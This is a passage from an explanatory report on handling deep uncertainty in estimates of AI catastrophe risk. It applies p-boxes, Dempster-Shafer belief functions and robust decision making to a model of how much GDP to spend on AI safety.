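3. **Assign a probability to each cell.** Under independence, two slices of 5% make a cell with a probability of 0.25%. If the analyst can defend a copula, its values at the cell's corners give the probability. If not, the cell probabilities become unknowns, which must be non-negative and must add up to 5% across each slice. A linear programme, a standard optimisation method, then finds the allocations that give the lowest and highest results.
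4. **Assemble the output box.** For each output level y, the lower curve is the total probability of the cells whose greatest output is at most y. The upper curve adds up the cells whose least output is at most y.

If some inputs have known distributions, the analyst can sample them by Monte Carlo and repeat the search for each draw. If the dependence between these inputs and the p-boxes is unknown, the analyst slices these inputs too.

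The analysis uses assumptions about dependence only in the third step, so an analyst can often do the computationally intensive model runs once and then compare several such assumptions.

Iskandar tests the procedure on a model of imported livestock, in which officials decide how many animals to test for disease before admitting a herd. The infection probability has a known range and an assumed median, and the cost of an outbreak has a range of 5 to 20 million and a mean of 10 million. The accuracy of the diagnostic test has precise distributions. With 20 slices for each of four inputs, there are 160,000 cells. Iskandar runs eleven scenarios, including these four:

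| Dependence | Median loss (millions) | Chance that the loss exceeds 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs independent | 0.308 to 2.912 | 0 to 47.7% |
| Infection and outbreak cost linked by a specified copula | 0.308 to 2.856 | 0 to 46.4% |
| Infection and outbreak cost linked in an unknown way | 0.308 to 3.024 | 0 to 50.2% |
| Those two linked to the test's accuracy in an unknown way | 0.308 to 3.080 | 0 to 52.5% |

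An ordinary simulation with one distribution per input gives a median loss of about 1.4 million in every scenario and does not show that the true median could be twice as high.

Iskandar concludes that dependence materially affects the results, but it raises the upper bound on the probability of a large loss by only about five percentage points, and the range was already 0 to 47.7% under independence. Most of that width comes from how little the analyst knows about infection and outbreak costs. Some of the smaller differences are probably numerical error. Removing an assumption should never narrow the bounds, yet in two of the other scenarios, allowing any dependence between the two measures of test accuracy lowers the upper bound on the median from 3.024 to 2.968 million. The comparison covers losses, not the best number of animals to test, so it doesn't show whether dependence would change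 the officials' decision.

In the running case, dependence can change the decision if φ, the share of the risk that spending can remove, is also uncertain. The ranking of the policies then depends on the mean of the removable risk, δ₀ × φ. Spending 5% becomes better than spending nothing when this mean reaches about 0.15%, and spending 15% becomes best at about 0.29%.

| What the analyst knows about δ₀ and φ | Dependence | Mean removable risk | Policies that could be best |
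|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's uniform distributions | Independent | 0.5% | 15% |
| Jones's uniform distributions | Unknown | 0.33% to 0.67% | 15% |
| Only their ranges and means | Independent | 0.5% | 15% |
| Only their ranges and means | Unknown | 0 to 1% | 0%, 5%, 15% |

In the bottom row, the removable risk can be zero because all the danger may lie in worlds where spending achieves nothing. An analyst who knows only the two means therefore needs either the distributions or some knowledge of the dependence to choose a policy. With Jones's distributions, spending 15% is best however the two inputs depend on each other, which supports that policy more strongly than the simulation that assumes they are independent.

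### When the bounds come out too wide

Sometimes the arithmetic is to blame. Growiec and Prettner's formula for p(doom), like the credal network's formula for δ₀, contains some quantities twice, and simple interval arithmetic treats each appearance as a separate quantity:

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Suppose p₁ is between 0.5 and 1 and each of the others is between 0.1 and 0.5. The simple calculation gives 0.75% to 47.5%, because it reaches its upper bound by setting p₃ to 0.5 in the first term and 0.1 in the second. Rearranging the formula so that each quantity appears once solves the problem:

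p₁p₂(1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄))

The range is now 0.95% to 37.5%. The original bounds contained the true range but were wider than the inputs justified.

When a formula is hard to rearrange, the analyst can cut the repeated quantity's range into pieces, calculate each piece separately and combine the results. Cutting the range of p₃ in half lowers the upper bound from 47.5% to 42.5%, and finer pieces bring it closer to 37.5%. Trying random values from each range is easier, but it can miss the extremes and give bounds that are too narrow. Finding the tightest bounds for a large fault tree can take an impractical amount of computing, although Ferson and colleagues note that safe but possibly too wide bounds take little computing.

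Computing time is a more serious obstacle for Iskandar's procedure. Jones's five uncertain inputs, with 20 slices each, would make 3.2 million cells, which is manageable for such a simple model. A larger model with 20 inputs and only five slices each would have about 95 trillion cells, and the computer would have to find the output's minimum and maximum in every one. If the output always rises or always falls as each input increases, the computer only needs to check the corners of each cell. Iskandar also suggests fixing the inputs that matter little, calculating only a sample of the cells, or replacing the model with a faster approximation. The last two introduce errors, and the analyst should add the approximation's error to the output box.

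Even a perfectly calculated p-box may be too wide to use. In Iskandar's earlier paper, a conventional analysis found that computer-assisted knee replacement was always worth its cost to the British health service. P-boxes using the same ranges for seven uncertain inputs left a small possibility that it wasn't. When Iskandar made the ranges ten times wider, the possible loss grew to at least £600,000.

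An analyst can narrow such a result by finding out which input contributes most to its width and learning more about that input. *Sensitivity in risk analyses with uncertain numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) adapts sensitivity analysis to p-boxes for this purpose. One more fact may be enough, such as a standard deviation, a single-peaked shape or the direction of a dependence. If two boxes for the same quantity rest on different reliable evidence, the analyst can keep only the region where they overlap. Ferson and colleagues call it "wishful thinking" to assume independence just to get a narrower answer.

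An extra assumption legitimately narrows the box only if it is true. Assuming a symmetric shape raised the lower bound in the first table from 42% to 85%, but symmetry would be hard to defend for AI risk, where the published estimates cluster near zero and have a long upper tail. The 2% maximum is also questionable, because it excludes the concerned group's estimate of 25%. If the analyst raises the maximum to 25% and keeps the mean at 1%, the chance that δ₀ exceeds 0.29% could be as low as 3%.

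## Using belief functions to separate evidence from ignorance

A range of 0.1% to 2% for δ₀ might come from good evidence that conflicts or from hardly any evidence at all. Dempster-Shafer theory lets an analyst keep these two situations apart. It grew out of Arthur Dempster's work on statistical inference and a 1976 book by Glenn Shafer, and its main tool is the mass function, m, which allocates a total weight of 1 to sets of outcomes. For any event A,

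Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B that lies wholly inside A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B that overlaps A = 1 − Bel(not A)

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) describes an event's belief as the probability that the evidence implies it, and its plausibility as the probability that the evidence does not contradict it. If all the mass is on single outcomes, the two are equal and the mass function is an ordinary probability distribution. If all the mass is on one set, the analyst knows only that the truth lies somewhere in that set.

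### Lohn's triplet

For a yes-or-no event, only three sets can hold mass. Lohn writes their masses as a triplet, [C, N, I], for certainty in catastrophe, certainty in no catastrophe, and ignorance. Catastrophe then has Belief C and Plausibility C + I. The player who has seen three faces of the die has the triplet [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] for rolling a star.

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how certain they are that the catastrophe will occur (or how strong the evidence for it is) and how certain they are that it will not (or how strong the evidence against it is). These two answers give C and N, and the remainder is ignorance. Lohn expects experts' certainty that the catastrophe will occur to be lower than the probability they give, as it was for the die player.

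The extra questions are necessary because many triplets fit the same probability. Lohn takes the probability to be C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. The concerned group's 25% could then mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], for people who think they know everything relevant, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], for people with almost no evidence either way. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. The group may also have said "probability" when they meant Belief, in which case the triplet might be [0.25, 0, 0.75].

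Two groups can even have the same Belief when their probabilities differ 250-fold. Lohn gives the sceptics [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], which works out at 0.1%, and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which works out at 25%. Both groups would then find the evidence for catastrophe equally weak, but would disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. In the running case, an analyst who used Belief and Plausibility as bounds on δ₀ would get 0.05% to 50% for the sceptics and 0.05% to 99.85% for the concerned group. Neither group could then rule out any of the three spending policies, although they would choose policies at opposite ends of the menu if they used their single probabilities.

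These triplets show only what is mathematically possible, and Lohn doubts that they describe the real groups. The concerned participants' argument that other species have gone extinct suggests a high C, and the sceptics' argument that the world changes slowly suggests a high N. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, so the two groups probably handled ignorance differently, but nobody asked them the question needed to quantify this.

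The meaning of a numerical ignorance estimate is unclear. Forecasters can test a probability by asking what bet they would accept, and sometimes by waiting for the outcome, but there is no comparable test for the claim that someone is 70% ignorant about AI. Lohn suggests asking what fraction of the necessary information the expert has, but to answer, the expert would have to know how much information is necessary. Lohn concedes that probabilities and triplets are both attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities. The case for triplets is that they communicate risk better, whether or not they are more accurate.

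### Combining two experts

A courtroom example, which Lohn adapts from Shafer, illustrates the theory's rules for combining evidence. A witness who is 80% reliable accuses one suspect of murder. Belief in that suspect's guilt is 0.8. The other 0.2 is ignorance, because an unreliable witness may still be right. The Plausibility of guilt is therefore 1. A second witness, who is 75% reliable, then accuses someone else.

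The witnesses can't both be reliable, but multiplying 0.8 by 0.75 gives a 60% chance that they are. This 0.6 is the conflict, K. Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the remaining cases:

m₁₂(A) = [the sum of m₁(B) · m₂(D) over all pairs whose overlap is exactly A] / (1 − K)

The chance that only the first witness is reliable is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and dividing by 0.4 gives 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.375 for the second suspect and leaves 0.125 as ignorance. Yager's rule leaves the 0.2 undivided and adds the probability of conflict to ignorance, on the view that a contradiction shows how little the jury knows.

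Lohn applies both rules to two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The result depends mostly on how the analyst assigns the remaining 85% and 80%.

| Where the remainder goes | The experts' triplets | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8] | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0] | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
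| Certainty of no catastrophe | The same | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | The same | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

In the top row, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so there is no conflict. The chance that both experts' evidence is uninformative is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, which leaves a Belief of 0.32. When the experts assign their remaining weight to safety instead, the conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29, and the weight on which both support catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. Dempster's rule divides this 0.03 by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 to get a Belief of 0.042, while Yager's rule leaves the Belief at 0.03 and adds the 0.29 to the Plausibility.

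The bottom two rows use discounting, in which the analyst multiplies an expert's C and N by a reliability score and moves the rest to ignorance. The conflict falls to 0.026, so the choice of rule hardly matters, but the result depends heavily on the reliability score. If the analyst considered both experts 90% reliable, Dempster's rule would give a Belief of 0.07 and a Plausibility of only 0.09. The same two interviews could therefore give a Plausibility of 0.09 or 0.58, depending on a score that neither expert supplied.

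An analyst can estimate the reliability of sources that have a track record. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) weights each source by how much it contributed to past mistakes in similar situations. The method outperformed eight other Dempster-Shafer methods on 16 benchmark datasets, and removing the historical weights reduced its performance more than any other change. Analysts can't learn such weights from past AI catastrophes, because there have been none.

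The 0.042 in the table is lower than either expert's estimate because, with no ignorance, Dempster's rule multiplies the experts' odds, (0.15/0.85) × (0.2/0.8). That is correct if both experts began at even odds and each then found separate evidence that made catastrophe less likely. But if they both began at 1%, each must have found strong evidence for catastrophe to reach 15% or 20%, and Bayes' rule combines that evidence into a probability of about 81%.

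The same thing happens with the three estimates in the running case. If an analyst enters 0.1%, 0.38% and 25% as triplets without ignorance, Dempster's rule returns a δ₀ of about 0.00013%, nearly 800 times lower than the sceptics' figure. That would mean spending nothing. An ordinary forecast already includes the forecaster's starting point, so an analyst can't treat it as a piece of evidence and multiply it by another.

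### When experts share their evidence

Dempster's rule also requires the experts' evidence to be independent. Ten experts who are each 15% certain of catastrophe and otherwise ignorant give a combined Belief of 0.80. If all ten based their 15% on the same article, the combined Belief should be only 0.15. This is a serious restriction because AI experts read many of the same papers.

Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret shared evidence differently. The analyst raises each expert's masses to a power, with the powers summing to 1, then multiplies the results and rescales them. With equal weights for the two experts who are 30% reliable, C is √(0.045 × 0.06), or 0.052, and the full triplet is about [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. The pooled belief lies between the two experts' values, and ignorance stays at 0.7, whereas Dempster's rule reduced it to about 0.5. Without ignorance, this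 method gives the geometric mean of the odds.

Lohn prefers this method to averaging because it has external Bayesianity, which means that the analyst can update on new evidence before or after pooling and get the same result. Lohn instead explains the property as meaning that the order of combining experts doesn't matter. The order does matter if the analyst pools them in pairs, because the last expert to join always gets half the weight. Pooling 0.1% with 0.38%, and the result with 25%, gives 2.5%, but starting with 0.38% and 25% and adding the 0.1% last gives 0.6%. The analyst should therefore pool all the experts in one step.

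Lohn's appendix describes a narrower case, in which two experts each combine their views with a third expert's before combining with each other. This is external Bayesianity if the third expert brings independent evidence and the other two update on it. If the analyst instead pools the third opinion with theirs, the order of combination makes no difference in this case, but the same is true of simple averaging, so this is no reason to prefer logarithmic pooling.

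The property also fails slightly when the triplets include ignorance. Suppose two experts hold [0.4, 0.1, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.4, 0.5], and new evidence has the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Pooling the experts and then applying Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 0.35, while updating each expert and then pooling gives 0.36.

### Carrying masses through the spending model

A triplet treats the catastrophe as the uncertain outcome. An analyst can also treat δ₀ as uncertain and assign mass to ranges of its values. Suppose the analyst sees a 0.3 chance that a reassuring reading of the evidence is right, which would put δ₀ between 0 and 0.1%, and a 0.5 chance that a more worrying reading is right, which would put it between 0.5% and 2%. The remaining 0.2 is the chance that neither reading is useful, in which case the analyst knows only that δ₀ is at most 10%.

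Spending 5% of GDP beats spending nothing when δ₀ is above 0.29%. Only the range from 0.5% to 2% lies entirely above that point, so the Belief that δ₀ exceeds it is 0.5. The range from 0 to 10% lies partly above it, so the Plausibility is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Spending 15% becomes best at 0.57%. The Plausibility that δ₀ exceeds this second point is still 0.7, but the Belief is zero because the range from 0.5% to 2% starts just below it.

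Denœux explains that the analyst propagates a mass function by running each set of inputs through the model and moving that set's mass to the resulting set of outputs. The slices that Iskandar's algorithm cuts from a p-box are also masses on ranges. Losses are in years of consumption per person, as before.

| Mass | Range for δ₀ | Loss if spending 0% | Loss if spending 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 to 0.1% | 0 to 0.12 | 0.18 to 0.26 |
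| 0.5 | 0.5% to 2% | 0.61 to 2.44 | 0.59 to 1.83 |
| 0.2 | 0 to 10% | 0 to 12.20 | 0.18 to 8.44 |
| Expected loss | | 0.31 to 3.70 | 0.38 to 2.68 |

In the bottom row, the lowest expected loss is the mass-weighted average of the low ends, and the highest is the mass-weighted average of the high ends. The mean of δ₀ can be anywhere from 0.25% to 3.03%, so each of the three policies is best for some way of dividing the masses. The uninformative "no higher than 10%" has the smallest mass, 0.2, but accounts for more than 70% of the width of that range. An analyst who wants to narrow the range should therefore try to replace it with something more informative.

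### Turning a triplet back into a probability

Someone who wants to minimise a single expected loss must convert the masses into probabilities, which can be done in several ways. Lohn's C/(C + N) is the two-outcome case of what *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) calls the relative belief transform. The best-known alternative divides the mass on a set equally among its members, which for a triplet gives C + I/2. *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (Smets, 2013) calls the result a pignistic probability, from the Latin *pignus*, a bet. The plausibility transform makes each outcome's probability proportional to its Plausibility, which gives (C + I)/(1 + I).

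| Triplet | C/(C + N) | Pignistic | Plausibility transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Sceptics, [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Die, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| [0.15, 0, 0.85] | 1 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The sceptics' triplet, which Lohn built to represent 0.1%, becomes 25% under the pignistic rule, the same as the concerned group's estimate. Lohn's formula does worst in the bottom row, where an expert with slight evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance gets a probability of 1.

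Smets distinguishes a credal level, where people hold beliefs that a mass function may describe well, from a pignistic level, where they have to act and only probabilities protect them from a Dutch book. The main axiom is that, when a random draw decides between two bodies of evidence, converting each one to a probability and averaging the results should give the same answer as averaging the masses and then converting. Smets proves that, with a few further conditions, only the equal split satisfies this axiom. Lohn's formula violates it. For example, the formula turns [0.1, 0, 0.9] into 1 and [0, 0.3, 0.7] into 0, which average 0.5, but it turns the average of the two triplets into 0.25.

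A long-standing weakness of equal division, though, is that it depends on how the analyst lists the outcomes. If "catastrophe" becomes "catastrophe from misuse" and "catastrophe from misalignment", the 0.996 assigned to ignorance in [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] is split among three outcomes instead of two, and the pignistic probability of catastrophe rises from 0.499 to 0.665. Smets answers that the decision maker must choose a list before betting. Denœux replies that there is often no clear basis for the choice, and cites a proof that finer and finer lists can move the expected value anywhere between its lower and upper bounds. *Decision Making with Partially Consonant Belief Functions* (2012) adds that people took up belief functions largely to avoid this kind of equal split. *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) objects that the rule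 has no parameter for how much a decision maker dislikes ambiguity.

The plausibility transform fits Dempster's rule better, since an analyst can combine evidence and convert to probabilities in either order and get the same answer. But Denœux knows of no argument for basing decisions on it. *The intersection probability* (2022) proposes, as a minimal test, that each outcome's probability should lie between its Belief and its Plausibility. With only two outcomes, all three formulas pass, so the test can't be used to choose among them.

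For rare events, the choice of formula can affect the result more than the experts' judgments do. Suppose an expert sees no evidence for catastrophe but admits to more than about 1.1% ignorance, as almost any honest expert would. The pignistic rule then gives catastrophe a probability above 0.57%, which is enough to make spending 15% the best policy. If the same expert has any evidence against catastrophe, Lohn's formula gives a probability of zero, and the government should spend nothing.

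### How a 1% outcome becomes certain

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote about the rule in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). In the usual version, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion, while each gives a brain tumour 1%. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) calculates that the conflict is 0.9999 and that the tumour becomes certain after rescaling.

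Much the same could happen with AI. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that AI progress will stall, and another is 99% sure that people will build very advanced AI and keep it under control. Each gives the remaining 1% to catastrophe. Catastrophe is the only outcome that both experts give any weight, so Dempster's rule makes it certain, even though each is 99% sure it won't happen. The last column of the table treats Belief and Plausibility as bounds on δ₀.

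| Treatment | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility | Policies that could be best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| The same, after merging the two safe outcomes | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0% |
| The same, with each expert 99% reliable and the safe outcomes kept apart | 1.5% | 2.0% | 15% |
| Yager's rule | 0.01% | 100% | 0%, 5%, 15% |
| Dubois and Prade's rule | 0.01% | 2.0% | 0%, 5%, 15% |
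| Averaging the masses | 1% | 1% | 15% |

The top two rows use the same opinions and the same rule, but the belief in catastrophe falls from certainty to 1 in 10,000 when the analyst treats the two reasons why it wouldn't happen as one.

Defenders of Dempster's rule say it gives the right answer to the question the analyst asked. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) points out that the rule assumes the sources are infallible. Each expert gave the other's favoured outcome a probability of exactly zero, so if neither can be wrong, both safe outcomes are impossible and only catastrophe remains. If they can be wrong, the analyst should discount their judgments before combining them. The table shows that a 1% allowance for error lowers the combined belief in catastrophe from certainty to 1.5%.

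*DSmT*, which advocates a rival theory, rejects a similar defence by Rolf Haenni. One of its objections is that the experts' numbers make no difference, since Dempster's rule would make catastrophe certain even if both experts had given it one chance in a million. That seems right as a criticism of applying the rule to undiscounted opinions, but not of the advice to discount them first, because the one-in-a-million figures would then affect the result.

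Other researchers changed the rule. Li and colleagues describe Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's version as keeping the uncertainty in a conflict instead of normalising it away. When two experts contradict each other, the analyst assigns the conflicting mass to "one or the other". For the AI experts, this puts 98% on "progress stalls or people keep control", which preserves their agreement that catastrophe is unlikely. Yager's rule assigns the same mass to complete ignorance and loses this agreement.

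Using Dempster's rule only when conflict is low may not make it reliable. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that there is no theoretical way to decide beforehand when the result is trustworthy. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) gives an example in which the second of two equally reliable doctors has no effect on the result, whatever the level of conflict. For AI, suppose one expert puts 0.7 on "progress stalls" and 0.3 on "progress stalls or people keep control", while another puts 0.5 on catastrophe and is otherwise ignorant. Dempster's rule returns the first expert's masses unchanged, because that expert gave no mass to any set of outcomes that includes catastrophe. The result would be the same if the second expert had put 0.1 or 0.9 on catastrophe.

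### Pearl's objections

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made a deeper criticism, which would apply even if experts never disagreed. *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990) interprets Belief as a probability of provability, the chance that the evidence proves the event. An engineer diagnosing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty. Belief gives the chance that a fault in that component is the only possible explanation, and relying on it could lead the engineer to test or replace the wrong parts. Similarly, a government setting a budget for AI safety needs to know how likely a catastrophe is, rather than how likely the evidence is to prove that one will happen.

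Pearl does find a use for such a quantity in planning, where a builder may want to know the chance that shortages will force a change of design. But Dempster's rule discards contradictions as impossible, whereas in planning a contradiction means the builder can't meet all the requirements, which may well happen.

Pearl also shows that mass functions can't express some common kinds of partial knowledge. Suppose an analyst knows that each of two safeguards has a 1/2 chance of failing but knows nothing about how the failures are related. Each of the four joint outcomes, such as both failing or only the first failing, could then have a probability of zero, so none of them can be given any mass. But the analyst must have a Belief of 1/2 in each of four statements: that the first safeguard fails, that it works, that the second fails, and that it works. Each statement would need its own mass of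 1/2, for a total of 2, but masses must sum to 1. A credal set can represent this knowledge.

Dempster's rule also sometimes gives too precise an answer. In a puzzle Pearl uses, one of three prisoners will be executed, and each is equally likely to be chosen. Prisoner A asks an honest guard to name one of the other two who will be spared, and the guard names B. If the guard always names B when free to choose, A's chance of execution is 1/2. If the guard avoids naming B whenever possible, it is 0. Nobody knows the guard's habits, so the evidence supports only a range from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, which doesn't reflect this ignorance.

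Several researchers replied to Pearl. *The Transferable Belief Model and Other Interpretations of Dempster-Shafer's Model* (2013) sets out Smets's position that Belief measures a person's conviction directly and doesn't bound a hidden probability, so clashes with probability bounds don't count against it. Pearl answers in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* that the link to probability protects users from conclusions that defy common sense. According to Pearl, Shafer replied that the prisoners puzzle misapplies Dempster's rule, which needs a connection between evidence and conclusion that holds only for the occasion. Pearl found that distinction hard to define or test. Enrique Ruspini and colleagues argued that a probability of provability is the best an analyst can get. Pearl objected that analysts usually know more than they can express that way, as with the two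 safeguards.

The dispute bears on whether Belief and Plausibility can serve as bounds on δ₀. Mathematically, every mass function defines a credal set with those bounds, as Cuzzolin (2026) explains in *Statistical inference with belief functions*. The problem arises when the analyst combines sources. Lohn's experts give 15% and 20%, and a credal set containing both opinions has those figures as its bounds, but Dempster's rule gives 4.2%. Lohn accepts that conflicting evidence can invalidate the interpretation as bounds, and calls the variety of combination rules and their strange results an important shortcoming.

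Even Pearl, whom Lohn quotes, thought belief functions were a rich language for describing evidence, close to the way people summarise what they have observed. His view supports asking experts the two extra questions more than it supports the arithmetic that follows. The arithmetic is not widely used outside AI either. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, find that evidence-based methods suit problems where knowledge is lacking, but that probabilistic methods still dominate and the alternatives have seen limited use in everyday risk management.

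Pearl proposed using belief functions only to describe evidence, then converting them into likelihoods and combining those with a reasonable prior. This would avoid the false precision in the prisoners example and force an analyst to state the prior, which Dempster's rule leaves unstated. But for AI catastrophe, the prior is itself in dispute. The experts' estimates of 15% and 20% combine to 4% with a prior of even odds and to 81% with a prior of 1%, and no record of past cases shows which prior to use.

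## Testing policies across many futures without assigning a likelihood

An analyst who can't settle on a prior can start with the policies and ask under what conditions each would turn out badly. Robust decision making (RDM), which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed around 2000, is a procedure for answering that question. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts assign likelihoods at the end, if at all, and only to the conditions that turn out to matter.

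### Running every policy through every future

The analyst first lists the uncertainties, the policies, the relations that determine outcomes from both, and the measures of success. In the running case, the main uncertainties are δ₀ and φ (the share of the risk that spending can remove). The policies are spending 0%, 5% and 15% of GDP, the relations are Jones's formulas, and the measure is the loss in years of consumption per person.

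A computer then picks many combinations of the uncertain inputs, each of which counts as one future. RDM spreads the samples across each input's range, so values of δ₀ near 1.9% are sampled as often as values near 0.2%, regardless of how likely anyone thinks they are. A Monte Carlo simulation would pick likely values more often. RDM commonly uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into equal slices and draws once from every slice. The analyst runs every policy in every future and keeps all the results.

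Large models need a more selective sample. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical assessment of RDM, takes its example from an early study in which Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should add technology subsidies to a carbon tax. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, far too many to test every combination, so they used a search algorithm to pick out 1,611 varied futures. They accepted a future only if the model also reproduced the previous 50 years of economic history, a check that nobody can apply to futures for AI catastrophe.

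### Regret

RDM studies often judge a policy by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best available policy would have done there:

regret(s, f) = L(s, f) − the smallest loss that any policy has in future f

If φ is 0.5, as in Jones's baseline, and δ₀ is between 0.1% and 2%, the regret of spending nothing is largest when δ₀ is 2%. Spending 15% would then have saved 0.61 years of consumption.

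| Policy | Largest regret (years) | Where it occurs | Where regret exceeds 0.05 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 0% | 0.61 | δ₀ = 2% | δ₀ above 0.57% |
| Spend 5% | 0.31 | δ₀ = 2% | δ₀ above 0.81% |
| Spend 15% | 0.14 | δ₀ = 0.1% | δ₀ below 0.34% |

The cut-off in the last column, about 18 days of consumption, is arbitrary. A decision maker who minimizes the worst regret (the minimax regret rule) would spend 15%.

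The relations can be uncertain too, and here they matter more than the probability. Correcting the apparent mix of time units in Jones's calibration would make mitigation ten times as costly. An analyst who isn't sure which accounting is right can run each policy under both. The largest regret is then 0.61 years for spending nothing, 0.51 for spending 5% and 1.73 for spending 15%. Spending 15%, which had looked safest, is now the worst of the three, even though the range for δ₀ hasn't changed.

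Each future in the running case is a value of δ₀, so the analysis still treats catastrophe as a matter of chance but leaves open which chance is right. It would be a mistake to use futures in which AI either does or doesn't kill everyone. In a future where only spending 15% prevents extinction, spending nothing has a regret of about 122 years. Under minimax regret, that one future would determine the choice of policy, however far-fetched it was.

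### Finding where a policy fails

With two or more uncertain inputs, a list of the futures in which a policy fails is hard to read. Analysts use scenario discovery to look for a short description of those futures, usually with an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM).

PRIM starts with a box that contains every run. According to the documentation of TMIP-EMAT, a modelling tool for transport planners, the algorithm tries cutting off the runs with the highest or lowest values of each input, makes the cut that most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs, and repeats the process on those runs. It is "patient" because each cut is small.

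Analysts measure the result by its coverage, the share of all failures that the box contains, and its density, the share of runs inside the box that are failures. In a worked example in EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, 89 of 882 runs are of interest. The first box holds 45 runs, all of them of interest, so its density is 100% and its coverage is 51%. But the box restricts six inputs at once, which is a lot for an official to keep in mind. Lempert (2016) lists interpretability as an aim alongside coverage and density.

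For the running case, we vary δ₀ from 0.1% to 2% and φ from 0 to 100%, and count spending 15% as a failure wherever it does worse than spending nothing. It fails in about 32% of evenly spread futures. The table compares some hand-picked boxes.

| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| φ below 10% | 31% | 100% |
| φ below 20% | 54% | 88% |
| φ below 50% | 83% | 54% |
| φ below 40% and δ₀ below 1% | 51% | 87% |

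The box with two conditions does no better than "φ below 20%", so the analyst may as well use the simpler one. None of the boxes fits very well, because the true boundary is a curve. Spending 15% fails wherever δ₀ × φ is below about 0.22%. An analyst who notices this can give PRIM the product as an extra input.

Jones's model is small enough for scenario discovery without an algorithm. Jones plots when any spending is worthwhile, and the plot shows that it isn't where the risk is low and mitigation is ineffective. The model's formulas give the level of risk, δ₀, above which some spending is worthwhile. With φ at 0.5, that threshold is 1.6% if spending a year's GDP would remove a tenth of the removable risk, 0.24% if it would remove half, and 0.07% if it would remove nine-tenths. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% could therefore support some spending, while someone who puts it at 1% could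 reasonably oppose all of it. They might disagree mainly about whether safety work is effective.

### Revising the policy, then asking about likelihood

After finding where a policy fails, the analyst tries to repair it. The government might spend 15% at first and stop if researchers find that little of the risk is removable. In a future where spending achieves nothing, stopping after two of the ten years would cut the cost from 0.18 years of consumption to about 0.04.

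This repair depends on a signpost, an early observation that shows which kind of future has arrived. Good signposts are hard to find for AI, as shown by the 2023 debate's search for questions that would narrow the disagreement.

The analyst considers likelihood only at this stage, and only has to judge whether the box in which φ is below 20% is likely enough to change the choice of policy. This is easier than estimating the probability of AI catastrophe. If the analyst weights the futures evenly within the box and evenly outside it, spending 15% is the best of the three original policies as long as the box is less than about 65% likely, and spending nothing is best only if the box is more than about 92% likely. Two officials who put the chance that mitigation is nearly useless at 10% and 60% can therefore agree on the 15% budget without settling their disagreement.

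Robalino and Lempert similarly mapped which carbon tax policy did better for each combination of two probabilities, one for severe climate damage and one for an economy that departs from classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The tax with subsidies did better when both probabilities were moderate or large.

### A lake with an unknown threshold

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) uses a simple simulation of a village beside a clear lake to compare maximising expected utility with the precautionary principle and with robust strategies. Development brings the village money but sends phosphorus into the lake, and above some unknown concentration the water turns murky, perhaps permanently.

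ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a course exercise, sets out the model and reruns part of it. The lake keeps 20% of its phosphorus from one year to the next and recycles an extra 0.25 units a year once the concentration passes the threshold. The village gains 1 for each unit of pollution it allows and loses 10 for each year the lake is murky, with future years discounted at 3%. Evidence from nearby lakes suggests a threshold of about 0.8, but it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9.

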